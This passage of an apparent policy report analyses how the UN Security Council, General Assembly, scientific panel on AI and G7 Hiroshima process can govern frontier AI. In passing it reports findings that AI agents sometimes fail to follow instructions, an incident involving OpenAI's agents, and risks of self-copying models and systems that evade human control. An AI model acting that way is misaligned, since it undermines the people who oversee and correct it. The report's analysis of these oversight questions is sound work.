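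Verification would be much harder, since states would have to let outsiders examine their companies' most valuable models. Licensing would require the Council to accept that governments may forbid a frontier model. The meeting could not settle any of this, because it was a briefing with no text to adopt.

### Where the permanent five stand

The United States has changed its position the most, from convening the 2024 meeting to refusing international control of AI in 2025. President Donald Trump repeated the refusal at the General Assembly the day before the 2026 meeting. He said the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

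In the Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. This position allows dialogue, and Washington was discussing an incident-notification channel with Beijing that week. But it leaves little room for a Chapter VII resolution on how American companies train models.

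China wants AI governance to involve many countries and the UN. In 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*). In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council that countries urgently needed a consensus on global governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*). A year later Fu warned against "digital hegemony" and called for public oversight of technology companies.

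In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) praised the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel as important platforms for building consensus. The General Assembly created both, and neither can bind China, so this support for the UN does not show that China would support binding Council rules.

Russia's deputy ambassador said in 2026 that reducing the risks of AI means first of all keeping it under human control, but that each state should decide on its own controls. 尚 and 谭 also report that he said international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Consensus would let any participant block a decision, and an intergovernmental process would give companies and researchers no say in the decisions.

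France and Britain are the most open to common rules. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the 2026 meeting, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. He compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. But France also has its own stake in AI. The day before the meeting, President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that his country intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models.

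British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband took the executives' warnings as an admission that governments could not leave safety to them. But he planned to pursue a single set of global standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Even a permanent member that wanted binding standards might reasonably prefer a group where no member has a formal veto, although the G20 cannot make law.

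### November's debate and December's resolution

On 24 November 2026, under Latvia's presidency, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres told members they had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technology from destabilising peace. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) says he wanted agreement on shared baselines for frontier systems and shared ways to evaluate and verify risks. He pointed to the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel as the means to build this cooperation.

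The Council also had a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which had met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues. The group could help governments with few AI specialists understand a draft, but because it is informal, it has no power to adopt one.

On 7 December the Council adopted resolution 2840, on protecting medical care in armed conflict. Thirteen members voted in favour, and the United States and Russia abstained. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care* (2026), the resolution calls on all parties to ensure that new technologies, including AI-enabled and autonomous systems, do not undermine the protection of medical care. It also affirms that human judgment and control over lethal autonomous weapons are needed to comply with the law of war.

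The paragraphs on AI and autonomous weapons probably create no new legal duties, since the first only "calls on" the parties and the second only "affirms" a principle. Xinhua's summary mentions neither a "decides" paragraph nor Chapter VII. The resolution "demands" other conduct, such as letting medical staff through and not disrupting hospitals by digital means. Many of those demands restate the law of war, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Security Council Addresses Attacks on Health* (2026) describes the resolution as reaffirming states' obligations. An army that used an AI system to attack a protected hospital would already be breaking that law.

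The Council said it intended to consider measures against attackers, including through its existing sanctions regimes, so violations could have consequences. But the resolution covers how warring parties treat the sick and wounded, not the training, testing or release of frontier models.

### The case that the veto makes the Council useless

The United States rejects international control of AI and can veto any draft resolution. It may not need to use its veto, because drafters tend to remove whatever they expect a permanent member to block. The Council has held meetings on AI for more than three years without adopting a rule on the safety of frontier AI.

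Abolishing the veto would not solve this problem. Suppose the Council voted fourteen to one for a limit on training, with the United States against. The limit would be legally binding, but the United States has most of the relevant computing power and would have strong reasons to ignore it, and nobody could realistically force it to comply. Forums without a veto also fail to reach agreement. Global Issues reports that around 100 countries pushed for negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 but failed to secure them.

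Another complaint is that the Council is too slow. In a commentary on the 2025 debate, the Stimson Center observed that AI technologies evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form. Resolution 1373 shows that the Council can move quickly when the permanent members want the same thing, but they do not want the same thing on frontier AI.

The Council is therefore close to useless for limiting frontier AI development while the American position lasts, but it has better prospects of agreeing on rules against terrorists' use of AI, as resolution 1540 suggests. Resolution 2840, which includes a paragraph on AI, also passed when two permanent members that disliked it withheld their votes instead of vetoing it. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was still part of global discussions on AI, though it was not leading them.

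### Acquiescence and its price

Some see the veto as an advantage for an AI agreement. A Security Council resolution can pass only if neither the United States nor China votes against it, so it would at least start without open opposition from either country. The General Assembly could adopt a text over American objections, but the text might have no effect on the most important AI companies.

The argument is correct about the voting rule, but it proves less than it seems to. A government's reasons for acquiescing can range from enthusiasm for a text to a decision that it is not worth a public fight. The American abstention on resolution 2840 does not show whether the United States accepts the resolution's wording on AI, since a government may abstain because of a different paragraph.

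The permanent members are also most likely to let a text pass when it places no burden on them. Their agreement to a request about hospitals is poor evidence that they would accept inspections of their data centres. If the Council did adopt binding inspections, the lack of a veto from the United States or China would be strong evidence that both were willing to accept them.

The five vetoes do not match the distribution of AI power. Russia is not one of the leading AI developers, but it could block a rule that the United States and China had both accepted. South Korea and Japan matter to the supply of chips, but they have no veto and are often not on the Council.

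Finally, the veto makes a resolution hard to undo. A resolution with no end date stays in force until the Council adopts another one to end it, and any permanent member can veto that too. If the United States let a binding AI rule pass in 2027, a later president could not repeal it if China objected. The agreement would be more durable than a political commitment, but a cautious government would have one more reason to block it, especially if it set a technical threshold that might soon be out of date. Drafters could address that worry with an expiry date, but then any permanent member could veto each renewal.

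## What a General Assembly resolution can and cannot do

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so a majority of its members can adopt a text on AI even if the United States and China both oppose it. But such a text almost never creates legal duties, even for the countries that voted in favour.

### Recommendations to states

Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter set out what the General Assembly may discuss and recommend. Under Article 10, it can discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to states and to the Security Council. Article 11 covers general principles of peace and disarmament, though the Assembly must refer any question that requires action to the Council. Article 13 covers studies and the development of international law, and Article 14 covers the peaceful settlement of situations that could harm relations between countries.

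Article 12 of the UN Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is handling it, unless the Council asks for one. In practice the two bodies often work on the same conflict, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in a 2004 opinion. The article would hardly affect a general resolution on AI, because such a resolution would not concern a particular dispute.

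A General Assembly resolution urging states to test powerful AI models would not be legally binding, so a government could vote for it and then test nothing without breaking any law. Since 1950 the Assembly has claimed the right to take up a threat to the peace when a veto blocks the Security Council, but even then it can only recommend measures.

### How the Assembly decides

Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. A simple majority is enough for most other matters. The threshold for an AI resolution would therefore depend on its content. Advice on testing methods could pass by a simple majority, while a text that treated AI as a security threat or spent UN money would probably need two-thirds.

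Abstentions do not count as votes. When the Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The other 72 members took no part. The motion therefore had the support of 98% of the votes that counted, cast by 61% of the membership.

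The General Assembly adopts most resolutions without a vote. Its president asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. Sponsors prefer this because outvoting a powerful country does not change that country's behavior. They usually accept weaker wording to win over the governments they want to influence. A reluctant government may stay silent to avoid standing almost alone in a recorded vote.

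A government that does not ask for a vote on a resolution may still object to it. No government asked for a vote when the Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025. Less than six months later, the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members and called the panel and its related forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

### Binding decisions inside the UN

The Assembly can give orders within the UN. It can instruct the Secretary-General and set up subsidiary bodies. Under Article 17 it approves the budget and decides each member's share, which the member has a legal duty to pay. A member whose arrears reach two years' contributions can lose its vote under Article 19. Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had just paid enough to fall below that limit when the Assembly met to appoint the AI panel.

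Large countries have defied the rule that members must pay their share of UN expenses. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the peacekeeping costs the Assembly had approved counted as UN expenses. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay for certain missions, and the other members eventually gave up trying to take away their votes.

The Assembly's power to create bodies has proved more useful against determined opposition. In December 2016, after Russian vetoes had blocked the Security Council on Syria, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up an office to collect evidence of crimes there. The office relied on voluntary donations at first and later moved to the UN's regular budget. It has gathered evidence for prosecutors in national courts, but the Assembly could not give it the right to enter Syria.

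An AI oversight body would face a similar limit. The Assembly could hire evaluators to test any open-weight model, because anyone can download one. The evaluators could examine the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic only with the company's permission or if a government compelled access. Funding could also be a problem, since the United States and China together are assessed about 42% of the UN's regular budget.

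### Resolutions as evidence of custom

A resolution can contribute to binding law by helping to show that a rule has become customary international law. A rule becomes customary when states follow it and believe the law requires them to. Governments rarely announce that belief, but an Assembly vote is one of the few occasions when nearly all of them take a position on the same text, so courts treat it as possible evidence of what they believe.

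A General Assembly resolution can be evidence of a rule of customary international law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which the Assembly had requested, the International Court of Justice said that a court must examine the resolution's content and the conditions of its adoption, and ask whether states accepted the rule as law. A series of resolutions may also show that acceptance developing over time.

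The nuclear resolutions failed this test. From 1961 the Assembly repeatedly declared, by large majorities, that using nuclear weapons was illegal. But nuclear-armed states and their allies objected, and several of the resolutions drew substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The court concluded in 1996 that the resolutions showed deep concern about nuclear weapons but did not establish a legal ban.

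A majority that wanted to restrain frontier AI would probably meet the same obstacle. In a 1969 case about the North Sea continental shelf, the court said that the practice behind a new custom should include the practice of states whose interests are specially affected. For frontier AI, those are above all the United States and China. If both let their companies train whatever they like, repeated resolutions against such training would be evidence of disagreement.

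### Launching or adopting a treaty

The other route to harder law is a treaty. The Assembly can call a conference to negotiate one, or adopt a finished text itself and open it for signature. No single country can stop the process if the sponsors have enough votes.

A General Assembly vote can rescue a treaty that a few states have blocked under a consensus rule, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons and forbids exports that a government knows would be used for genocide or certain other atrocities. The Assembly called a conference to negotiate it, which had to decide by consensus because the United States insisted. The conference failed to agree in 2012, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a second attempt in March 2013.

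Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty then took the same text to the General Assembly, where three objections could not block it. The Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and the treaty entered into force in December 2014. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia also abstained and has not joined. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, voted in favour and signed, but President Trump announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

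Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty did without a consensus requirement from the start. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to hold a conference under the Assembly's rules, which allow decisions by majority. The nuclear-armed states boycotted it. In July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining.

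The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and rejected any claim that it contributed to customary law, which could have bound them without their joining.

An AI treaty made this way could likewise bind only countries with no frontier developers. It might still have more practical effect than the nuclear ban, because American AI companies depend on foreign chip suppliers, and a treaty could require its parties to stop supplying unlicensed projects. However, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a UN member and has no vote in the Assembly.

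### The AI resolutions so far

The Assembly has used neither route for civilian AI. Its main resolutions on the subject are recommendations, apart from 79/325, which created two new bodies.

| Resolution | Adopted | Who led it | Main content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | Austria | Asks the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons | 152 to 4, 11 abstentions |
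| 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | United States | Encourages safe, secure and trustworthy civilian AI, with safeguards and testing | No vote |
| 78/311 | 1 July 2024 | China | Urges help for developing countries in building AI capacity | No vote |
| 79/239 | December 2024 | Netherlands and South Korea | Affirms that international law applies to military AI; asks for states' views | 159 to 2, 5 abstentions |
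| 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica, as co-facilitators | Creates the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote |

The American resolution of 2024 concentrates on safeguards over the life of an AI system, though it also covers access for poorer countries. The Chinese resolution of the same year concentrates on access and calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which suited a country facing American restrictions on chip sales. Each government supported the other's resolution, which was fairly easy because neither text required them to change anything.

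Resolutions on military AI also call for little, but they have divided states more. Russia and North Korea voted against resolution 79/239. In late 2025, several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, opposed a text on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. Talks on a binding instrument for autonomous weapons take place mostly in Geneva, outside the Assembly.

Under the 1996 test, the conditions of resolution 78/265's adoption are strong, since no country opposed it and more than 120 sponsored it, but its content is much weaker. It "encourages" states to develop safeguards and calls on them to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, which human rights law already implies. A court could cite the resolution to confirm that existing law covers AI, but would struggle to find in it a duty to stop a company from training a particular model.

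### A scientific panel without a budget

Governments had agreed in principle to create the two bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The details took months more to negotiate (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China, wanted robust help building AI capacity and warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for surrender. The European Union cared most about the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

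Under the UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, so they can tell governments what the evidence shows about a danger but not which law to pass. They review existing research and have no mandate to test models.

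The Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military AI. It told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources rather than new money, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate, provided the donations are made public. In its first report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have done its work without them.

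Guterres chose the panel's proposed members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to his statement *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel includes two Americans, despite their government's vote, and two Chinese members.

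The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). In the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

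The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments want evidence before they act, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive proof. The panel could not say with confidence how AI will affect jobs overall, or how much it raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. It catalogued many corporate, national and international rules for AI but found little evidence of whether they work.

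#### How independent is it?

An article in Tech Policy Press, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argues that the panel has not established its independence from industry or states. Governments appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list, and the panel has to publish in time for the Global Dialogue, a political deadline it does not control. Ukraine abstained in February partly over a related concern, saying that the Russian nominee had close links to state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

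The panel has some protection from outside influence. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after appointment. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. But the resolution does not require the panel to publish members' disclosures, so outsiders may have to take much of this on trust. In February, Britain asked the panel to publish its procedures for handling evidence and disagreements.

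The panel is more independent in one respect than its best-known model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, but the Assembly's resolution gives them no such role in the AI panel's reports. An earlier proposal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have let an advisory council revise the wording by a two-thirds vote and approve the final text, to encourage political support.

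The Assembly's design makes it easier for the scientists to say something unwelcome, but also easier for a government to ignore them, because that government never agreed to the text. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's value depends on whether it can combine independence and expertise with political legitimacy. Losing the vote of the leading AI power weakened its legitimacy from the start, though support from 117 other governments gave it a wide base.

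### The Global Dialogue

The second body is a yearly meeting of at most two days. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to GDN Online, it was never meant to produce a treaty. Guterres opened it by warning that societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

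The formal result of each Dialogue is a summary by its two chairs. The summary can record where governments agree, but they do not adopt it, and it commits none of them. The chairs of the next session, in New York in 2027, must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

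### The call for a framework within a year

At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent and credible oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to implement it.

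He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly an appeal to governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in developing countries.

A framework could take several legal forms, and the Assembly would have to adopt something different for each.

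The Assembly could attach a declaration of common safety and testing principles to a resolution and recommend them to states. The resolution would need only a simple majority, unless members treated the subject as a matter of peace and security. This could plausibly happen by November 2027, because the 2027 Dialogue and the review that follows already give governments a timetable.

**An oversight body.** The present panel may only assess research and must avoid prescribing policy. For independent evaluation, the Assembly would have to widen the panel's mandate or create a new agency, with a budget approved by a two-thirds majority. Without agreements giving it access to closed models, such an agency would be limited to published information and whatever developers chose to share.

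To make the safety measures binding, the Assembly would have to call a conference to negotiate a treaty and choose the conference's rules. The United States could block the text if the rules required consensus, as Iran did with the Arms Trade Treaty, or stay away if they allowed voting, as it did from the talks on the nuclear weapons ban treaty. A year would be enough to agree on the conference's mandate but probably not on a treaty.

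An AFP report in The Express Tribune describes international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That is a fair judgement of a binding treaty in 2027 but too gloomy about a declaration, since the Assembly has already adopted several texts on AI and could pass another over American objections. The timing is awkward because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and governments had not chosen his successor when he made the call.

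Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the firms that build AI must be held accountable, Xinhua reported, but a resolution, like a treaty, can affect them only through governments. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, proposed a more direct approach: a country buying AI services should be able to cut them off in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. A small state could write that into its own contracts without waiting for the UN, although it may have little bargaining power alone against a frontier AI company. The Assembly could recommend a standard clause for many governments to use.

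### The charge of powerlessness

Nothing the Assembly has created can inspect a data centre, stop the release of a model or fine a company. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and the Dialogue cannot make decisions. Neither is allowed to deal with military AI, which includes some of the uses that worry states most. States deliberately wrote most of these limits into the resolution.

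Defenders reply that the two bodies set the agenda and give every country the same evidence. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised AI during the Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. These numbers are often used to show the UN's growing attention to AI, but they are weak evidence that the two bodies set the agenda. AI changed enormously over those nine years, and leaders would have talked about it whether or not the panel existed.

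Participation in the Dialogue is better evidence. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI. If that count is right, the Assembly brought in governments that smaller forums had not reached. Attending gave them a chance to be heard, but it does not show that anyone changed policy as a result.

The argument about shared evidence is stronger. The panel's account of the July incident with OpenAI's agents was part of the background to the Security Council's September meeting, where the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, spoke. A diplomat from a country with no AI laboratory could cite the same findings as an American diplomat. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the panel published a brief on testing AI systems in local languages, in which models often perform worse and can be less safe. Few governments would have known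 to test for these problems on their own.

Climate change offers a precedent for what could follow. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, the Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. Shared science gave negotiators a common starting point, though it did not stop emissions from rising for decades afterwards. The United States took part in those negotiations and ratified the convention, but it has opposed even the scientific panel on AI. The Assembly may decide as early as its next session whether that panel continues.

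## The G7 and the Hiroshima AI Process

In October 2023, five months after its leaders took up the subject, the G7 issued a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on civilian AI only in March 2024. The G7's code is not binding, but since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports on how they follow it, and 44 organisations have done so.

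### Seven governments and a rotating chair

The G7 grew out of a meeting of leaders at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975. Because it has no secretariat, the country holding the yearly presidency hosts the leaders' summit and chairs the meetings of ministers. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States will hold it in 2027. The European Union takes part but never holds the presidency. The group has no formal powers and exists mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views, as the Danish newspaper B.T. explains in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026).

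Officials known as sherpas negotiate the leaders' texts in advance. Every member has to agree, so a single government can remove or weaken a passage it dislikes. In May 2026, for example, France wanted the digital ministers to address AI's environmental impact, and the United States resisted. The final text covered the subject only in terms of energy consumption, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). When members cannot agree on a text, the country chairing the G7 can publish its own account of the discussion, which commits the others to very little.

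### From Hiroshima to a code of conduct

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders agreed on a common goal of trustworthy AI but accepted that their countries might regulate it differently. They wanted technical standards to reflect "shared democratic values", according to Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders 'take stock' of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*. They also told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI, and this work became the Hiroshima AI Process.

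On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders issued two voluntary texts for organisations that develop advanced AI. The International Guiding Principles contain eleven short points, and the International Code of Conduct expands them into eleven actions. That December, digital ministers placed both texts in a wider policy framework, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group and partner in the process.

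| Aim | What developers should do under the code |
|---|---|
| Find and reduce risks | Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life; monitor for vulnerabilities and misuse after release; give priority to safety research |
| Inform others | Report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do; share information, including on incidents, with other developers and governments |
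| Manage the organisation | Adopt policies on governance and risk; invest in security; protect personal data and intellectual property |
| Support the wider system | Help users identify AI-generated content; contribute to technical standards |
| Serve the public | Develop AI for global challenges such as health and climate change |

The code lists dangers that developers should look for, including offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it largely leaves developers to judge which precautions are appropriate, and it sets no level of danger at which they must stop training a model.

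All eleven actions in the code are for developers to take. The governments endorsed the code but did not promise to pass laws, test models or act against companies that ignored it.

### Friends and partners

Only seven governments and the EU had negotiated the code, so Japan set out to find more supporters. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which countries that support the spirit of the process can join voluntarily. By August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). A parallel Partners' Community for companies, charities and international bodies began with 16 members in February 2025 and had 52 by October 2026.

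The Friends Group has met in person twice, both times in Tokyo. At the second meeting, in March 2026, ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches, and the World Bank announced an academy to build AI skills in poorer countries, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

The Friends Group shows that the code appeals well beyond the G7, but joining requires almost nothing of a government. Organisations from only eleven countries have reported on how they apply the code. 春夏冬 argues that adding members to the group will not by itself produce more reports.

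### How a company reports

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries, and opened the full reporting system on 7 February 2025.

The questions follow the eleven actions and cover subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, a simpler questionnaire meant to attract smaller firms (OECD, 2026). It has separate questions for companies that train models, those that build applications on them and those that only use them, and it also covers AI agents.

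OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the procedure:

1. An organisation in an eligible country answers every question and attests that, to the best of its knowledge, the answers are true.
2. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They may ask for supporting information that stays private.
3. The OECD publishes the whole report and lists the organisation under the Hiroshima process's brand.
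4. The organisation reports again at least every twelve months.

OECD staff do not assess whether the answers are true. If a company writes that it tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons and links to its testing policy, the OECD will check that the link opens but will not ask to see the tests. The OECD also states that a listing does not endorse a company's practices or certify that the company complies with the code.

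The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report or failing to report for more than a year. But the OECD has no inspectors, so it would probably have to learn of a false answer from a journalist, a whistleblower or another government.

### Who has reported

By 19 November 2026, the OECD's public register held 60 reports from 44 organisations. Organisations seem much more likely to report when their country holds the G7 presidency. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held it.

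| Country given in the register | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 2 (Denmark, Israel) | 1 (Luxembourg) |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The register has no reports from Italy, whose presidency created the system, or from Britain. It has none from China either.

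Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both years, so the register covers some of the most important developers. Meta and xAI have never filed. Mistral and Amazon were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to use the new questionnaire, but neither had a 2026 report on the register by mid-November. Many of the organisations that did report, such as the Paris public transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, have little to do with frontier AI. The OECD intended this when it opened the system to organisations that only use AI, but it makes the total a poor guide to how many frontier developers take part.

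Some organisations have also stopped reporting. Nine of the 25 that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had filed nothing new within the twelve months allowed, and their old reports were still on the register.

### What analysts have made of the reports

The OECD's own analysis, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, compared approaches to identifying and managing risk in 20 submissions from organisations in different industries and countries. Many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" of evaluation, according to Zawya's summary of the findings, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

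That finding is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about safety. The analysts relied on organisations' own reports, and because participation was voluntary, careless developers were probably underrepresented. A second OECD review, which will cover reports submitted by 1 September 2026, should be more useful because analysts will be able to compare some companies' answers over time.

Reporting may also help the organisations themselves. Participants described several internal benefits, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This is plausible, since a company asked about incidents may discover that nobody is responsible for handling them. However, the participants were volunteers giving feedback to a sponsor of the scheme, which may have made their accounts more favourable.

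Outside commentators have mostly called for more use of the reports. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* proposes a council of governments, companies and other groups to review them, publish the best practices and suggest improvements to the code. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the G7's network of think tanks, calls for common risk indicators and peer review.

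Common indicators would make companies' reports easier to compare. Two companies can both report that they test their models with simulated attacks, even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other spent six months. A shared measure, such as hours of expert testing per model, would let readers tell them apart. G7 ministers seem to have noticed the problem, because in December 2025 they asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand.

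### Law, standards and procurement

The code has most clearly influenced domestic policy in Japan, where ministries built the Hiroshima principles into their AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. Like the code, those guidelines are voluntary.

The OECD warns companies that taking part in Hiroshima reporting does not count as compliance with any other framework. Its staff designed the questionnaire to match other risk-management methods, so a company may be able to reuse its answers, but a regulator need not accept them.

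In June 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) urged G7 leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and require the shutdown of AI systems that evade human control. It argued that voluntary commitments cannot give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights.

Public procurement would be an easier way than legislation to get companies to file Hiroshima reports. In their declaration of May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) recognised that guidelines for buying AI could improve transparency and accountability in government, but they did not connect this to the reports. If G7 governments bought AI only from companies with a current report, companies would have a commercial reason to file one, and parliaments might not need to pass new laws. The answers would still be unchecked, but a company that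 gave a false one could lose a contract.

### Canada puts adoption first

Canada's presidency kept the Hiroshima process going but gave it a different purpose. At Kananaskis in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity and launched a plan to help businesses adopt AI. They cited the process as a way to build trust in AI and so encourage people to use it.

G7 members seem to have kept most of the promises they made at Kananaskis. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto tracks compliance after each summit, and *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports average compliance of 91% with the digital commitments made there. The United States scored 84%. The average for the G7's AI and quantum commitments as a whole is 74%.

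These scores are evidence against the common view that G7 statements are worthless. But a government that promises to encourage AI adoption usually wanted to do so already, and the scores measure what governments do, not whether companies follow the code.

### The Évian summit

France made secure AI the first priority of its ministerial meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026. Ministers from all seven countries, including the United States, commended the revised reporting system. They also planned talks on making countries' methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. Those talks would involve an international network of government bodies that test AI.

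Two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down worldwide without advance notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). The other six governments and their companies lost access three days before the Évian summit began, and the G7 had no commitment that could have stopped the US order.

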